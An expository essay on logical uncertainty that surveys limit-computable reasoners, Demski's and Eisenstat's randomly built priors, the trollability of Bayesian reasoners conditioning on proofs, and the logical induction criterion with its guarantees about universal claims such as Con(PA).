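A fully coherent, limit-computable reasoner can't give every true Π1 sentence a limiting probability above some fixed positive number, however small. Let c be the greatest lower bound on the limiting probabilities of true Π1 sentences, and suppose that c is positive. Then some true Π1 sentence π has a probability below 1.4c. The conjunction of π with any other true Π1 sentence is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence, so its probability is at least c. Conditional on π, every true Π1 sentence therefore has a probability of at least c/(1.4c), or about 0.71. These conditional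 probabilities are still coherent and limit-computable, so the thermostat argument rules them out, and c can't be positive.

### What the reasoner can give up

A participant in an online discussion asked whether logical inductors become certain of a universal claim as they observe more of its instances. One reply was that they don't, and that no other method could either. The argument was that PA can express "the method's probability for ψ tends to 1", so some sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own probability doesn't tend to 1. Assuming that a method is right about every sentence therefore leads to a contradiction.

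The reply confused two requirements, and its author later added a correction. No method of this kind can be right about every sentence, but the test-and-trust rule is right about every Π1 sentence. The self-referential sentence in the argument isn't a Π1 sentence. Its probability fails to tend to 1 if, for some k, the probability is below 1 − 1/k infinitely often, which takes three alternating quantifiers to state. In the correction, the author also notes that methods with such guarantees can give probabilities of almost 1 to false sentences.

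This correction seems right, but the original reply also assumed that the method respects negation and implication in the limit. Under that assumption, the thermostat argument shows that the method cannot be certain even of every true Π1 sentence. So a reasoner can use the test-and-trust rule only if it accepts some incoherence.

The incoherence arises between sentences with different numbers of quantifiers, and it persists in the limit. Suppose a reasoner uses the test-and-trust rule for Π1 sentences and the counting rule for Π2 sentences. Let θ again be the Π2 sentence equivalent to "P_m(θ) < 1/2 for infinitely many m". At first the reasoner has confirmed no instances of θ, so its probability is 0. This low value confirms the first instance, and the counting rule then keeps the probability at 1/2 or more forever. So θ is false, but its limiting probability is at least 1/2. The reasoner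 also becomes certain of a true Π1 sentence, "P_m(θ) never falls below 1/2 after stage t", which PA proves incompatible with θ. In the limit, the reasoner would pay a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the Π1 sentence is true, and at least fifty cents for a similar ticket on θ. At most one ticket can pay out, so the reasoner is certain to lose at least fifty cents.

A reasoner could avoid this loss by having no opinion about sentences such as θ. It could restrict itself to Π1 sentences, their negations and finite combinations of these, whose truth values are limit-computable and coherent with one another. These include Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA), but not the twin prime conjecture in its usual form. Mercier and colleagues reject a similar restriction as "draconian", but they are considering computable probabilities, which would leave only sentences with bounded quantifiers. The restriction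 is milder when probabilities only need to be limit-computable, although most mathematicians would still want an opinion about the twin prime conjecture.

More computing power would also help, but only up to a point. A reasoner that could tell which programs halt would know which Π1 sentences are true. It could add all of them to PA and build a completion by revisable guesses. It would then be coherent and certain of every true Π1 sentence. But the same derivation would apply one level up, so it would have to doubt some true Π2 sentences. According to the forum correction, a method can't always combine infinitely many of its own beliefs, but it can combine those of a weaker system, and each such step adds a quantifier.

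A reasoner without this extra power can stay coherent over the whole language if it doubts some true universal claims, as logical inductors do. The derivation gives an example. Once the program in step 3 has settled on an answer about χ, it is true that the answer will never change again. This claim is a Π1 sentence, and PA proves each of its instances because each one states the result of a finite calculation. But X contains the claim's negation, so the reasoner gives the claim a probability below 1. The reasoner is certain that the answer stays the same at every particular stage it could name, but it gives some probability to a change at a non-standard stage.

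The reasoner has some choice about which true claims to doubt. If it starts from PA together with Con(PA), it will be certain of Con(PA), and a program could add any computable list of true Π1 sentences in the same way. The derivation still produces a true Π1 sentence that the enlarged theory doesn't prove. The reasoner also has to know that the sentences it adds are true. If it added Goldbach's conjecture and the conjecture were false, its theory would be inconsistent.

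For a reasoner that bets only on instances, keeping coherence and accepting the doubts seems less harmful than giving up coherence. Each instance of a true Π1 sentence still has limiting probability 1, so the doubts never make the reasoner lose a bet on a particular number, whereas an incoherent reasoner can face bets that guarantee a loss. But the doubts are a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the universal claims themselves are true, because a coherent reasoner of this kind will keep giving some true claims a probability near 0, however long it thinks.

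## Probabilities from randomly built theories

A coherent, limit-computable reasoner has to doubt some true universal claims, but it doesn't have to give any of them probability 0. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes a prior that gives a positive probability to every sentence the axioms don't refute. Demski defined it by building theories at random, rather than by applying Solomonoff's prior to a string of bits in which bit n is 1 if sentence n is true and 0 otherwise. The reason was that Solomonoff's prior ignores what the bits stand for, so a reasoner using it would still give some probability to a sentence's negation after learning that the sentence is true.

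### Demski's prior

Let μ be a probability distribution over sentences that gives every sentence a positive weight and favours short ones. The process runs as follows.

1. Start with the base theory, such as PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random from μ.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the base theory and everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

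P(φ) is the probability that the process ever keeps φ. Demski's own version starts without any axioms, but it works in the same way.

This P is coherent because the process almost surely produces a completion of the base theory. For any sentence φ, at least one of φ and its negation can be added to a consistent theory without making it inconsistent. Both have positive weight, so the process eventually draws and keeps one of them, and it can never keep both. It also eventually keeps every theorem, since adding a theorem can't make a consistent theory inconsistent.

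No program can carry out step 3 exactly, but a program can again keep sentences provisionally while it looks for contradictions. It approximates P(φ) by running repeated trials, each with a longer time limit t than the last. In each trial it builds a theory from scratch, spends time t looking for a contradiction whenever it adds a sentence, and stops when it has kept either φ or its negation. Early trials may keep inconsistent sentences, but a long enough search finds any given contradiction, so these mistakes become rarer as t grows. The share of trials that end with φ therefore tends to P(φ), which makes P limit-computable.

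### What the prior does with universal claims

If ψ is consistent with the base theory, it may be the first sentence drawn, so P(ψ) is at least μ(ψ). If ψ is unprovable, its negation may be the first sentence drawn, so P(ψ) is at most 1 − μ(¬ψ). Both bounds hold for universal claims, no matter how many of their instances are theorems.

One example is Con(PA), with PA as the base theory. Every P(C_n) is 1, but PA doesn't decide Con(PA), provided that PA proves nothing false. If Con(PA) has a weight of two in a million and its negation, which is one symbol longer, has a weight of one in a million, then P(Con(PA)) lies between 0.000002 and 0.999999.

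These bounds are wide, and the exact value depends on which sentences the process is likely to draw first. If no other sentence affected the outcome, the process would draw Con(PA) before its negation two times out of three, and P(Con(PA)) would be 2/3. But many other sentences can decide Con(PA) if the process draws them first. If the process keeps "ZF set theory is consistent", it will also keep Con(PA), because PA proves that the consistency of ZF implies Con(PA). If it keeps "PA is inconsistent and there are infinitely many twin primes", it will reject Con(PA). So the reasoner's confidence in Con(PA) depends partly on how μ weights sentences that have little to do with proofs in PA.

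The prior therefore violates the Gaifman condition. Demski acknowledges that seeing more and more instances doesn't make the probability of a universal claim approach 1. He thinks this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases.

The same thing happens with empirical claims. Add a predicate for "swan n is white" to the language of PA, and consider this sentence:

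"PA is inconsistent, and swan n is white exactly when n is smaller than the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction."

PA doesn't refute this sentence, so it has a positive probability. It implies that swan n is white for every standard number n, but also that some swan isn't white, so seeing white swans can never rule it out. The probability of "all swans are white" rises with each white swan but always stays below 1 by at least the weight of this sentence. A doubt that small wouldn't matter for most purposes, although other sentences of the same kind add to it.

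When a universal claim is provable but the proof is long, its probability still converges to 1. Demski suggests that until the reasoner finds the proof, the approximation treats the claim like any other unproved sentence, so its probability tends to rise as the reasoner confirms instances. He adds that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

### Keeping pace with longer and longer conjunctions

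A reasoner with a coherent limit can still lag behind as the conjunctions get longer. Suppose it gives each C_k for Con(PA) probability 1/2 until stage 2^k, when it finds a proof and switches to 1. For any fixed k, its probability for C_k ends at 1, as coherence requires. But at every stage n above 0, it still gives C_n probability 1/2, so it never learns to expect the next conjunction to be true.

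Uniform coherence is a condition on the P_n that rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues define it in *Inductive Coherence*, under the name in the title, which MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives as the replacement for "uniform coherence". Call a sequence of sentences ψ_0, ψ_1, ψ_2, … quickly computable if some program writes them out in order and reaches ψ_n in a time polynomial in n. The definition has three parts:

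1. P_n(0 = 1) tends to 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence implies the next, then P_n(ψ_n) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then the sum of their probabilities at stage n tends to 1.

A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable, so the definition also implies that the probability of each sentence converges and that the limit P_∞ is coherent.

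The third part applies to Con(PA) if C_n is the nth sentence of the first sequence and "0 = 1" is every sentence of the other two. PA proves C_n and refutes "0 = 1", so exactly one of the three is true. The sum P_n(C_n) + 2P_n(0 = 1) therefore tends to 1. Since P_n(0 = 1) tends to 0, P_n(C_n) tends to 1.

The same argument works for conjunctions that grow much faster. The sentence "no proof of at most 2^(2^n) symbols derives a contradiction in PA" is short even when n is large, and PA proves it for each n. A uniformly coherent reasoner's probability for it at stage n therefore tends to 1. The lower bound in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* implies that the shortest proofs of these sentences grow faster than 2^n symbols, so a reasoner that only searches proofs of up to 2^n symbols at stage n must become confident in the sentences without finding their proofs.

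The reasoner can still be uncertain of Con(PA) itself. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant 2015) proposed an earlier version of the definition and used the consistency of PA as an example. A commenter concluded that the reasoner would have to give every true sentence probability 1, and would therefore have to disbelieve some true sentences, presumably because of Sawin and Demski's theorem. Someone replied that when every instance is true, the probability of the nth instance at stage n tends to 1, but the probability of the universal claim may stay bounded away from 1. The commenter accepted the correction and restated what uniform coherence adds. Any coherent limit gives each fixed C_k probability 1, and uniform coherence also requires P_n(C_n) to tend to 1.

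### The modified prior

When Garrabrant posted his proposal on 14 August 2015, he left open whether any reasoner could satisfy it. Nine days later, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* showed that one could satisfy a revised definition, and credited the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein. The proof uses a variant of Demski's prior that draws programs instead of sentences.

Each random program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences. The process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the base theory and everything kept so far, and otherwise discards all of it. P(φ) is again the probability that φ ends up in the theory. If a program of ℓ bits prints only the consistent sentence φ, then P(φ) is at least 2^−ℓ, so every consistent universal claim still has a positive probability.

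The stage-n approximation draws 2^n strings of 2^n random bits each, runs each string as a program for 2^n steps, and keeps or discards the program's output so far. It searches for contradictions using proofs of up to 2^n symbols. It also rejects a set of sentences if, for some sentence φ, adding φ and adding its negation both lead to short contradictions. Without this check, the process could keep a set whose inconsistency it hadn't detected and then have to reject both φ and its negation.

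P_n(C_n) tends to 1 for Con(PA) because some program prints C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on. As n grows, the process becomes almost certain to draw this program fairly early. The program's list consists of theorems, so the process could reject it only if the lists it kept earlier were inconsistent, and a long enough proof search will already have exposed any such inconsistency. From some stage on, the process therefore almost always keeps the list, including C_n. But it may also keep the negation of Con(PA), which is consistent with the whole list, so P_n(Con(PA)) tends to a limit below 1.

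For a claim whose instances aren't theorems, such as "all swans are white", P_n(C_n) tends to L, the limit of P(C_n), but the probability of the claim itself tends to a lower value.

Calculating P_n exactly takes an enormous amount of computation, because a program has to consider every possible outcome of 2^n × 2^n random bits. At stage 5 that is 1,024 bits, with about 10^308 possible outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their guarantee concerns the stage by which the reasoner recognises a pattern, and that each stage may take exponential time or worse.

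Uniform coherence also covers only logical relations between claims. It doesn't require the reasoner to give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, or to learn that 90% of a property's instances are true. In 2016, MIRI treated respecting logical relations and learning statistical patterns as separate problems, and the methods that solved them seemed hard to reconcile.

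The modified prior probably fails at the second problem. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a predicate that records the tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of heads. Programs that predict every toss lose weight exponentially, because even good ones are often wrong. After 100 tosses, those that have been right throughout have a total weight of at most about 2^−88. But some programs print nothing about the first 100 tosses and start guessing at the next one. Specifying the starting point takes only around 13 bits, so these programs have far more weight, although they have learned nothing from the tosses. The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap, since other programs might do better by predicting only some of the tosses.

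### Updating on proofs as they arrive

Both approximations rebuild their random theories at every stage. A more orthodox Bayesian reasoner would have a single prior and condition on each theorem when someone proves it. Its earlier self would then approve of every change of belief. The prior can't be both computable and coherent over PA. But a computable prior can obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", because truth tables settle which sentences follow from which in propositional logic. The reasoner would learn everything else from proofs.

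Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone can manipulate such a reasoner's beliefs by choosing which proofs it sees, without showing it anything false. The simplest version, which the post credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that a program computes P as exact fractions and that P gives every sentence consistent with PA a positive probability. Let x be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

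The first step is to find a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. One always exists, because no computable assignment can give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a value below 1/2. So either some theorem has probability at most 1/2 given x, or some refuted sentence has probability at least 1/2 given x. In the second case, the refuted sentence's negation is a theorem with probability at most 1/2, so it can serve as t.

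Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is also a theorem. The chooser shows the reasoner a proof of this implication but not a proof of t. Conditioning on the implication rules out the case where x is true and t is false. The other cases keep their relative weights, so the odds on x go from P(x)/P(¬x) to

P(x and t)/P(¬x) ≤ 1/2 × P(x)/P(¬x).

The odds of x have at least halved. The new probabilities are still computable, so the chooser can find another theorem and do this again. Fourteen such proofs reduce the odds by a factor of at least 16,384, enough to take the reasoner from 99% confidence in x to below 1%. To raise the probability of x, the chooser does the same to its negation, and fourteen more proofs can take the reasoner from 1% to above 99%. Because PA never decides x, the chooser can keep moving the probability up and down forever.

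The Banach–Tarski paradox can cause such a shift in practice. It shows that the axiom of choice lets one cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. A mathematician who finds this implausible may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. A computable reasoner finds some true consequences of any sentence implausible, so the chooser can always find another "paradox" to show it.

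The problem also affects sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute, since the chooser can push their probabilities up and down until the proof or refutation is found. Demski had hoped to avoid this by conditioning on "PA proves t" instead of t, but he showed that a wide class of sentences can still be manipulated. He worries more about a reasoner misleading itself than about a hostile chooser. This seems the right worry, because a reasoner that looks for proofs also has to decide which ones to look for first.

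One response is that the reasoner should account for how the proofs were selected. Someone who sees only blue balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend picked them at random or went looking for blue ones. Demski thought a reasoner that modelled the chooser's strategy might be immune, but he didn't have a good way to build one.

### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a solution by Sam Eisenstat that changes only the consistency test in Demski's original process. The reasoner still draws sentences from μ, but discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. A program can check this with truth tables, so it can compute the resulting probabilities to any accuracy.

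Eisenstat's main idea was to treat the random sequence as a model of the order in which the reasoner learns things. When t is the nth theorem the reasoner sees proved, it conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is t", not just on "t is true". The probability of x is then the chance that x appears later in the sequence.

While x is undecided, the next sentence drawn is x with probability at least μ(x) and ¬x with probability at least μ(¬x). The probability of x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x), whatever the reasoner has seen. The chooser can show the reasoner that x implies t_1, t_2, t_3 and so on, and each implication gives the process a new way to rule out x, by drawing the negation of the implied sentence. But the total weight of these negations is at most 1, and x keeps its own weight throughout. In Garrabrant's version of the trick, by contrast, every new implication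 halves the odds again.

The probabilities also converge. Suppose that μ(x) = 0.01. One can choose a finite set of "important" sentences so that all the others have a combined weight below 0.0005. Until x is settled, each draw is at least twenty times as likely to be x as to be an unimportant sentence, so the process will almost always settle x using important sentences alone. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the important sentences, so at some point the reasoner has ruled out every assignment that it ever will. After that, new theorems can change the probability of x by only a few percentage points. Choosing a larger set of important sentences makes the possible change as small as one likes.

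The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, the process ends up excluding exactly the sentences that are inconsistent with PA together with the sentences already kept. The limit is then Demski's prior with the same μ, which is coherent over PA, so Con(PA) has the same limiting probability as before, strictly between 0 and 1.

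Under Eisenstat's prior, probabilities can swing widely before they converge. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* notes that fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01, because the weights add up to 1. For all the others, the lower bound allows the probability to fall below 1%. This is awkward for universal claims, since a claim has infinitely many similar instances and the prior can guarantee only finitely many of them a probability above any given positive level. Another commenter asks whether beliefs that someone can manipulate within these bounds tell us anything about the truth. The reply is that they still converge to a single value, which is better than endless oscillation but little help to a reasoner who needs an opinion now.

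The reasoner also starts with very little logic. Until it sees a proof that "all swans are white" implies "swan 5 is white", it treats the two sentences as unrelated and may give the universal claim a higher probability than the instance. It doesn't learn the chooser's habits either, so after a long run of theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from μ.

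The prior also doesn't guarantee that, as n grows, the reasoner will be confident by stage n of the nth in a series of longer and longer true conjunctions. If the reasoner sees nothing relevant to "no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction in PA" until long after stage n, its probability for that sentence at stage n depends mainly on μ and needn't be close to 1. Logical inductors are confident of such sentences by stage n when n is large, and their beliefs converge whatever the order of the proofs, but they don't change their beliefs by conditioning.

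## Logical induction: prices for instances and prices for the universal claim

A logical inductor changes its probabilities the way a market changes its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) for every sentence φ and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents for Goldbach's conjecture means the reasoner gives it a probability of 0.75. The prices count as good enough if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money from them.

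### Theorems, traders and exploitation

The reasoner learns theorems slowly. By day n, a program has listed finitely many of them, for example every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.

A trader is a program that writes out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes 50 cents. Without this restriction, there might be no safe prices. For example, suppose a sentence is equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes money at every price. If a continuous trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

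Many shares never pay out, because PA leaves some sentences undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world is an assignment of truth values that obeys the truth tables and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across all days and all plausible worlds has a lower bound but no upper bound.

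Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $5 down in any plausible world before then, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, these shares, which cost $5 in total, are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

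A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

### Setting the prices

The same prices have to keep every trader from exploiting them, so it isn't obvious that a program can compute them. The construction starts with a single trader, which might order 0.7 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling. At 70 cents it orders nothing, so it can't make money.

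When orders for one sentence depend on the prices of others, the reasoner needs a more general method. One rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any world. A program can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so the trader's total gain stays below $1.

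The reasoner combines all the traders into a pool and treats the pool as a single trader. The pool contains a copy of the kth trader for every k and every whole-dollar budget b. Each copy shrinks its orders when necessary so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world, and the reasoner then multiplies those orders by 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the pool can lose at most $2. If some trader exploited the market, a copy with a large enough budget would too. Its gains would still be unlimited after scaling, and the rest of the pool could lose at most $2, so the pool's gains would also be unlimited. But the reasoner sets its prices so that the pool gains less than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

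The resulting price is a weighted compromise. Suppose the pool contained only two traders, one with weight 1/2 that orders 0.8 − p shares and one with weight 1/4 that orders 0.2 − p. The price would be 60 cents, because at that price, after weighting, the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1.

Several properties hold because a trader could profit if they failed. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least 20 cents on each swing. Every price therefore converges, regardless of the order in which proofs arrive. If the limiting prices of φ and its negation added up to only 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each every day and gain about 10 cents each time. Arguments like these prove that the limit P_∞ is coherent. It is also limit-computable, because a program computes every P_n.

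### Prices for instances

The main theorem about instances is provability induction. It applies to any list of sentences ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, ... for which a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. P_n(ψ_n) tends to 1 if the theory proves every sentence on the list, and to 0 if it refutes every one.

To see why, suppose that P_n(ψ_n) fell below 90 cents infinitely often for a list of theorems. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof to appear, collect at least 10 cents of profit and repeat. It never holds more than one unproved share, so its possible losses are limited while its profits keep growing without bound. This counts as exploitation even if the proof of ψ_n takes 2^(2^n) days to appear, because the definition sets no deadline.

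If PA proves every instance of a universal claim, then every C_n is a theorem and P_n(C_n) tends to 1, as uniform coherence already required. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price of ψ_n then stays close to 1 on all later days, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

The theorem takes a stronger form for consistency. If f is any computable function and PA is consistent, the day-n price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction in PA" tends to 1. The function f can grow so fast that nobody could write out f(n) in digits, because the sentence only has to describe a program that computes f. Each of these sentences is a theorem, so the trader from provability induction enforces the result. The same holds for theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC set theory, if they are consistent.

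Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive taken alone, since a reasoner could assume that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. The test-and-trust rule does much the same for universal claims. But such a reasoner keeps trusting an inconsistent theory until it finds the contradiction, which may take extremely long. For a quickly computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n. For the false claims "no number equals 10^(10^n)", the test-and-trust rule gives the nth claim probability 1 − 1/n after n checks, whereas a logical inductor's day-n price for it tends to 0.

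A parallel theorem says that for any quickly computable list of programs that never halt, and any computable function f, the day-n price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, whether or not PA can prove that the programs never halt. If the price kept exceeding, say, 10 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares each time and waiting for PA to refute the sentence, which only requires running the program for f(n) steps.

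Logical inductors can also learn how often a property holds when it holds for only some instances. Suppose 90% of the sentences on a quickly computable list are true, PA decides each of them, and no trader can pick out a part of the list where the frequency is different. Then P_n(ψ_n) tends to 0.9. If the price kept falling below 0.85, a trader could buy at those prices and win about nine bets in ten. In 2016 MIRI treated respecting logical relations and learning such frequencies as separate problems, but the logical induction criterion implies both.

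### Prices for the universal claim

The non-dogmatism theorem applies to universal claims that PA leaves undecided. If PA doesn't refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0, and if PA doesn't prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1.

Suppose the theory doesn't refute φ, but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. On every day, φ is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1, so the trader's wealth in such worlds grows without limit. By definition, the trader exploits the market, even if it never receives any money. Similarly, if the theory doesn't prove φ but the price tends to 1, a trader can sell shares at prices above 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and its wealth grows without limit in plausible worlds where φ is false.

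Uniform non-dogmatism extends this to infinite lists. If a program can list the sentences ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, ..., and they are jointly consistent with the base theory, then there is a single ε > 0 such that P_∞(ψ_n) ≥ ε for every n. If ψ_n is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, we get a positive probability that all the axioms hold, although there are infinitely many.

Without such an ε, a trader could exploit the market. Suppose the language of PA had an added predicate for "swan n is white", and the market priced C_n at 1/(n+1), as Laplace's rule does. A trader could buy one share of C_1 for $1/2, one of C_3 for $1/4, one of C_7 for $1/8, and so on. After twenty purchases it would have spent less than $1 and would hold shares worth $20 in a world where all swans are white. So for a logical inductor, the limit of P_∞(C_n) can't be 0, and the probability that the next swan is white,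 given that all the earlier ones were, tends to 1.

The Occam bounds say how far a price must stay from 0 and 1. Let κ(φ) be the number of bits that a fixed universal machine has to read before it outputs φ. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every φ,

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ) if the theory doesn't refute φ, and

P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ) if the theory doesn't prove φ.

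One trader can enforce the lower bound for all sentences at once. For each k, it looks for sentences with prices below 4^−k × 2^−κ(φ) and spends 2^−k × 2^−κ(φ) dollars on each, which buys more than 2^k shares. The numbers 2^−κ(φ) add up to at most 1, so it spends at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, then for every k it would find a sentence that the theory doesn't refute, and some plausible world would make its holdings worth more than 2^k dollars. The trader has to use estimates of κ(φ) that improve over time, because no program computes κ exactly.

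A similar bound connects logical inductors with Solomonoff's prior M. Let b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on be new true-or-false symbols that the base theory doesn't mention. For a finite string of bits σ, let P_∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence that assigns the bits of σ, in order, to b_1, b_2 and so on as truth values. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every σ. If a market broke this bound, a trader could again exploit it by finding, for each k, a string σ priced below 4^−k × M(σ) and spending 2^−k dollars on it.

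P_∞ therefore learns from observations almost as well as Solomonoff's prior does. If a 20-bit program prints 1s forever and C is 1/1,000, the reasoner's doubts about the infinitely many bits add up to at most 20 × ln 2 + ln 1,000, or about 21, compared with 14 for M. Like M, P_∞ is only limit-computable, so this doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument.

The reverse bound fails. If bit n records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true, P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of bit sequences that describe completions of PA. M gives this set probability 0, because otherwise a program run on random bits could generate a completion of PA with positive probability, which is impossible.

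### A program that never halts

Let q be a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. If PA proves nothing false, then q never halts, but PA neither proves nor refutes this. Let H be the universal claim "q never halts", and let h_n be "q has not halted by step f(n)", with f(n) = 2^(2^n). f(10) is about 10^308, which is more steps than any computer could carry out.

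PA proves every h_n, so P_n(h_n) tends to 1. By non-dogmatism, the price of H tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose this limit is 0.8.

On each day n, exactly one of three sentences is true: "q never halts", "q halts by step f(n)" and "q halts, but only after step f(n)". The sum of their day-n prices tends to 1, as uniform coherence also requires. The price of "q halts by step f(n)" tends to 0, so the price of "q halts, but only after step f(n)" tends to 0.2. The same is true for any computable function that grows faster than f. The reasoner keeps a probability of 0.2 for q halting, but gives almost none of it to q halting by any time that a program could calculate. In the limit, all of it belongs to completions in which q halts at a non-standard step.

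A trader who buys 100 shares of H at 80 cents is $80 down in a plausible world where q halts, and after 1,000 shares it is $800 down. PA never rules out all such worlds, so the trader's possible losses have no limit and its strategy doesn't count as exploitation. The criterion therefore doesn't force the price of H to rise further, even though someone who knows that q never halts may think H is a bargain at 80 cents.

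Checking more instances can't close the gap between the limiting probabilities of the instances and the universal claim, because each instance "q has not halted by step k" is a theorem and already has limiting probability 1.

The gap also remains when the instances are observations that the theory leaves open. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the reasoner conditions on a quickly computable list of sentences, adding one each day, it becomes a logical inductor for the base theory with those sentences as extra axioms. If the extra axioms are "swan 0 is white", "swan 1 is white" and so on, they don't imply that all swans are white, because a proof could use only finitely many of them. So non-dogmatism applies to the enlarged theory, and the limiting price of "all swans are white" is still below $1.

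### How two logical inductors can disagree

The criterion allows limiting prices for H other than 0.8. We can change the limiting price by adding a trader to the pool. This trader has $36 and buys shares of H whenever they cost less than 90 cents. The new prices still form a logical inductor, because the added trader can lose at most $36, which isn't enough to cancel the unlimited gains that the pool would make if some trader exploited the market.

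If the price of H settled below 90 cents, the rich trader would keep buying until it had spent almost all its money and held about 40 shares. In a plausible world where H is true, it would gain about $4. The rest of the pool can lose at most $2, so the enlarged pool would gain about $2 or more. But the reasoner sets prices at which the pool gains less than $1. The price of H must therefore settle at 90 cents or above.

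By the same argument, a trader that sells H above 10 cents and can afford to lose $36 forces the price to settle at 10 cents or below. So there is a logical inductor for PA that ends up at least 90% sure that q never halts, and another that ends up at least 90% sure that it halts. In the limit, they still agree on whether q has halted by any given step.

The reasoner can also back a conjecture this way without adopting it as an axiom. With a little over $3,000, the rich trader can hold the price of H at 0.999 or more. If q halted, PA would refute H, the trader would lose its money, and the price would fall to 0. If H had been added as an axiom, the theory would then be inconsistent.

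### What the guarantees cost

The reasoner can't in general know when a price is close to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always exceeds 1 − ε. Such a function would let a program decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem of PA, which no program can do. The program would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for an ε and a day later than the one the function returns on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the program finds a proof. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so for a small enough ε the program finds such a day.

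The construction is also extremely slow. To test one list of prices for 100 sentences by brute force, the reasoner has to consider 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of truth values, and it may have to test a huge number of lists before it finds a good one. The running time also depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time abysmal and don't intend the method for practical use.

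The reasoner also cannot direct its effort at a chosen conjecture. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He quoted John Morgan's account of how experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of both, although it had no direct bearing on Poincaré's.

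Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor does learn from analogies if they consist of two quickly computable lists whose corresponding sentences tend to be true together. If mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses, an efficient trader could presumably use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of matching lists. The reply also seems to work better for instances than for conjectures. A trader with good judgement about a long list of decidable sentences profits repeatedly, but the Poincaré conjecture is a single sentence, so it settles only one bet.

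### Whether a computable reasoner could do better

Logical inductors violate the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues defend this by pointing out that no computable reasoner with a coherent limit can satisfy it. By the thermostat argument, such a reasoner can't even give every true Π1 sentence a limiting probability above some fixed positive number. A rival method would therefore have to give up coherence or computability to avoid leaving some true universal claims with probabilities near 0.

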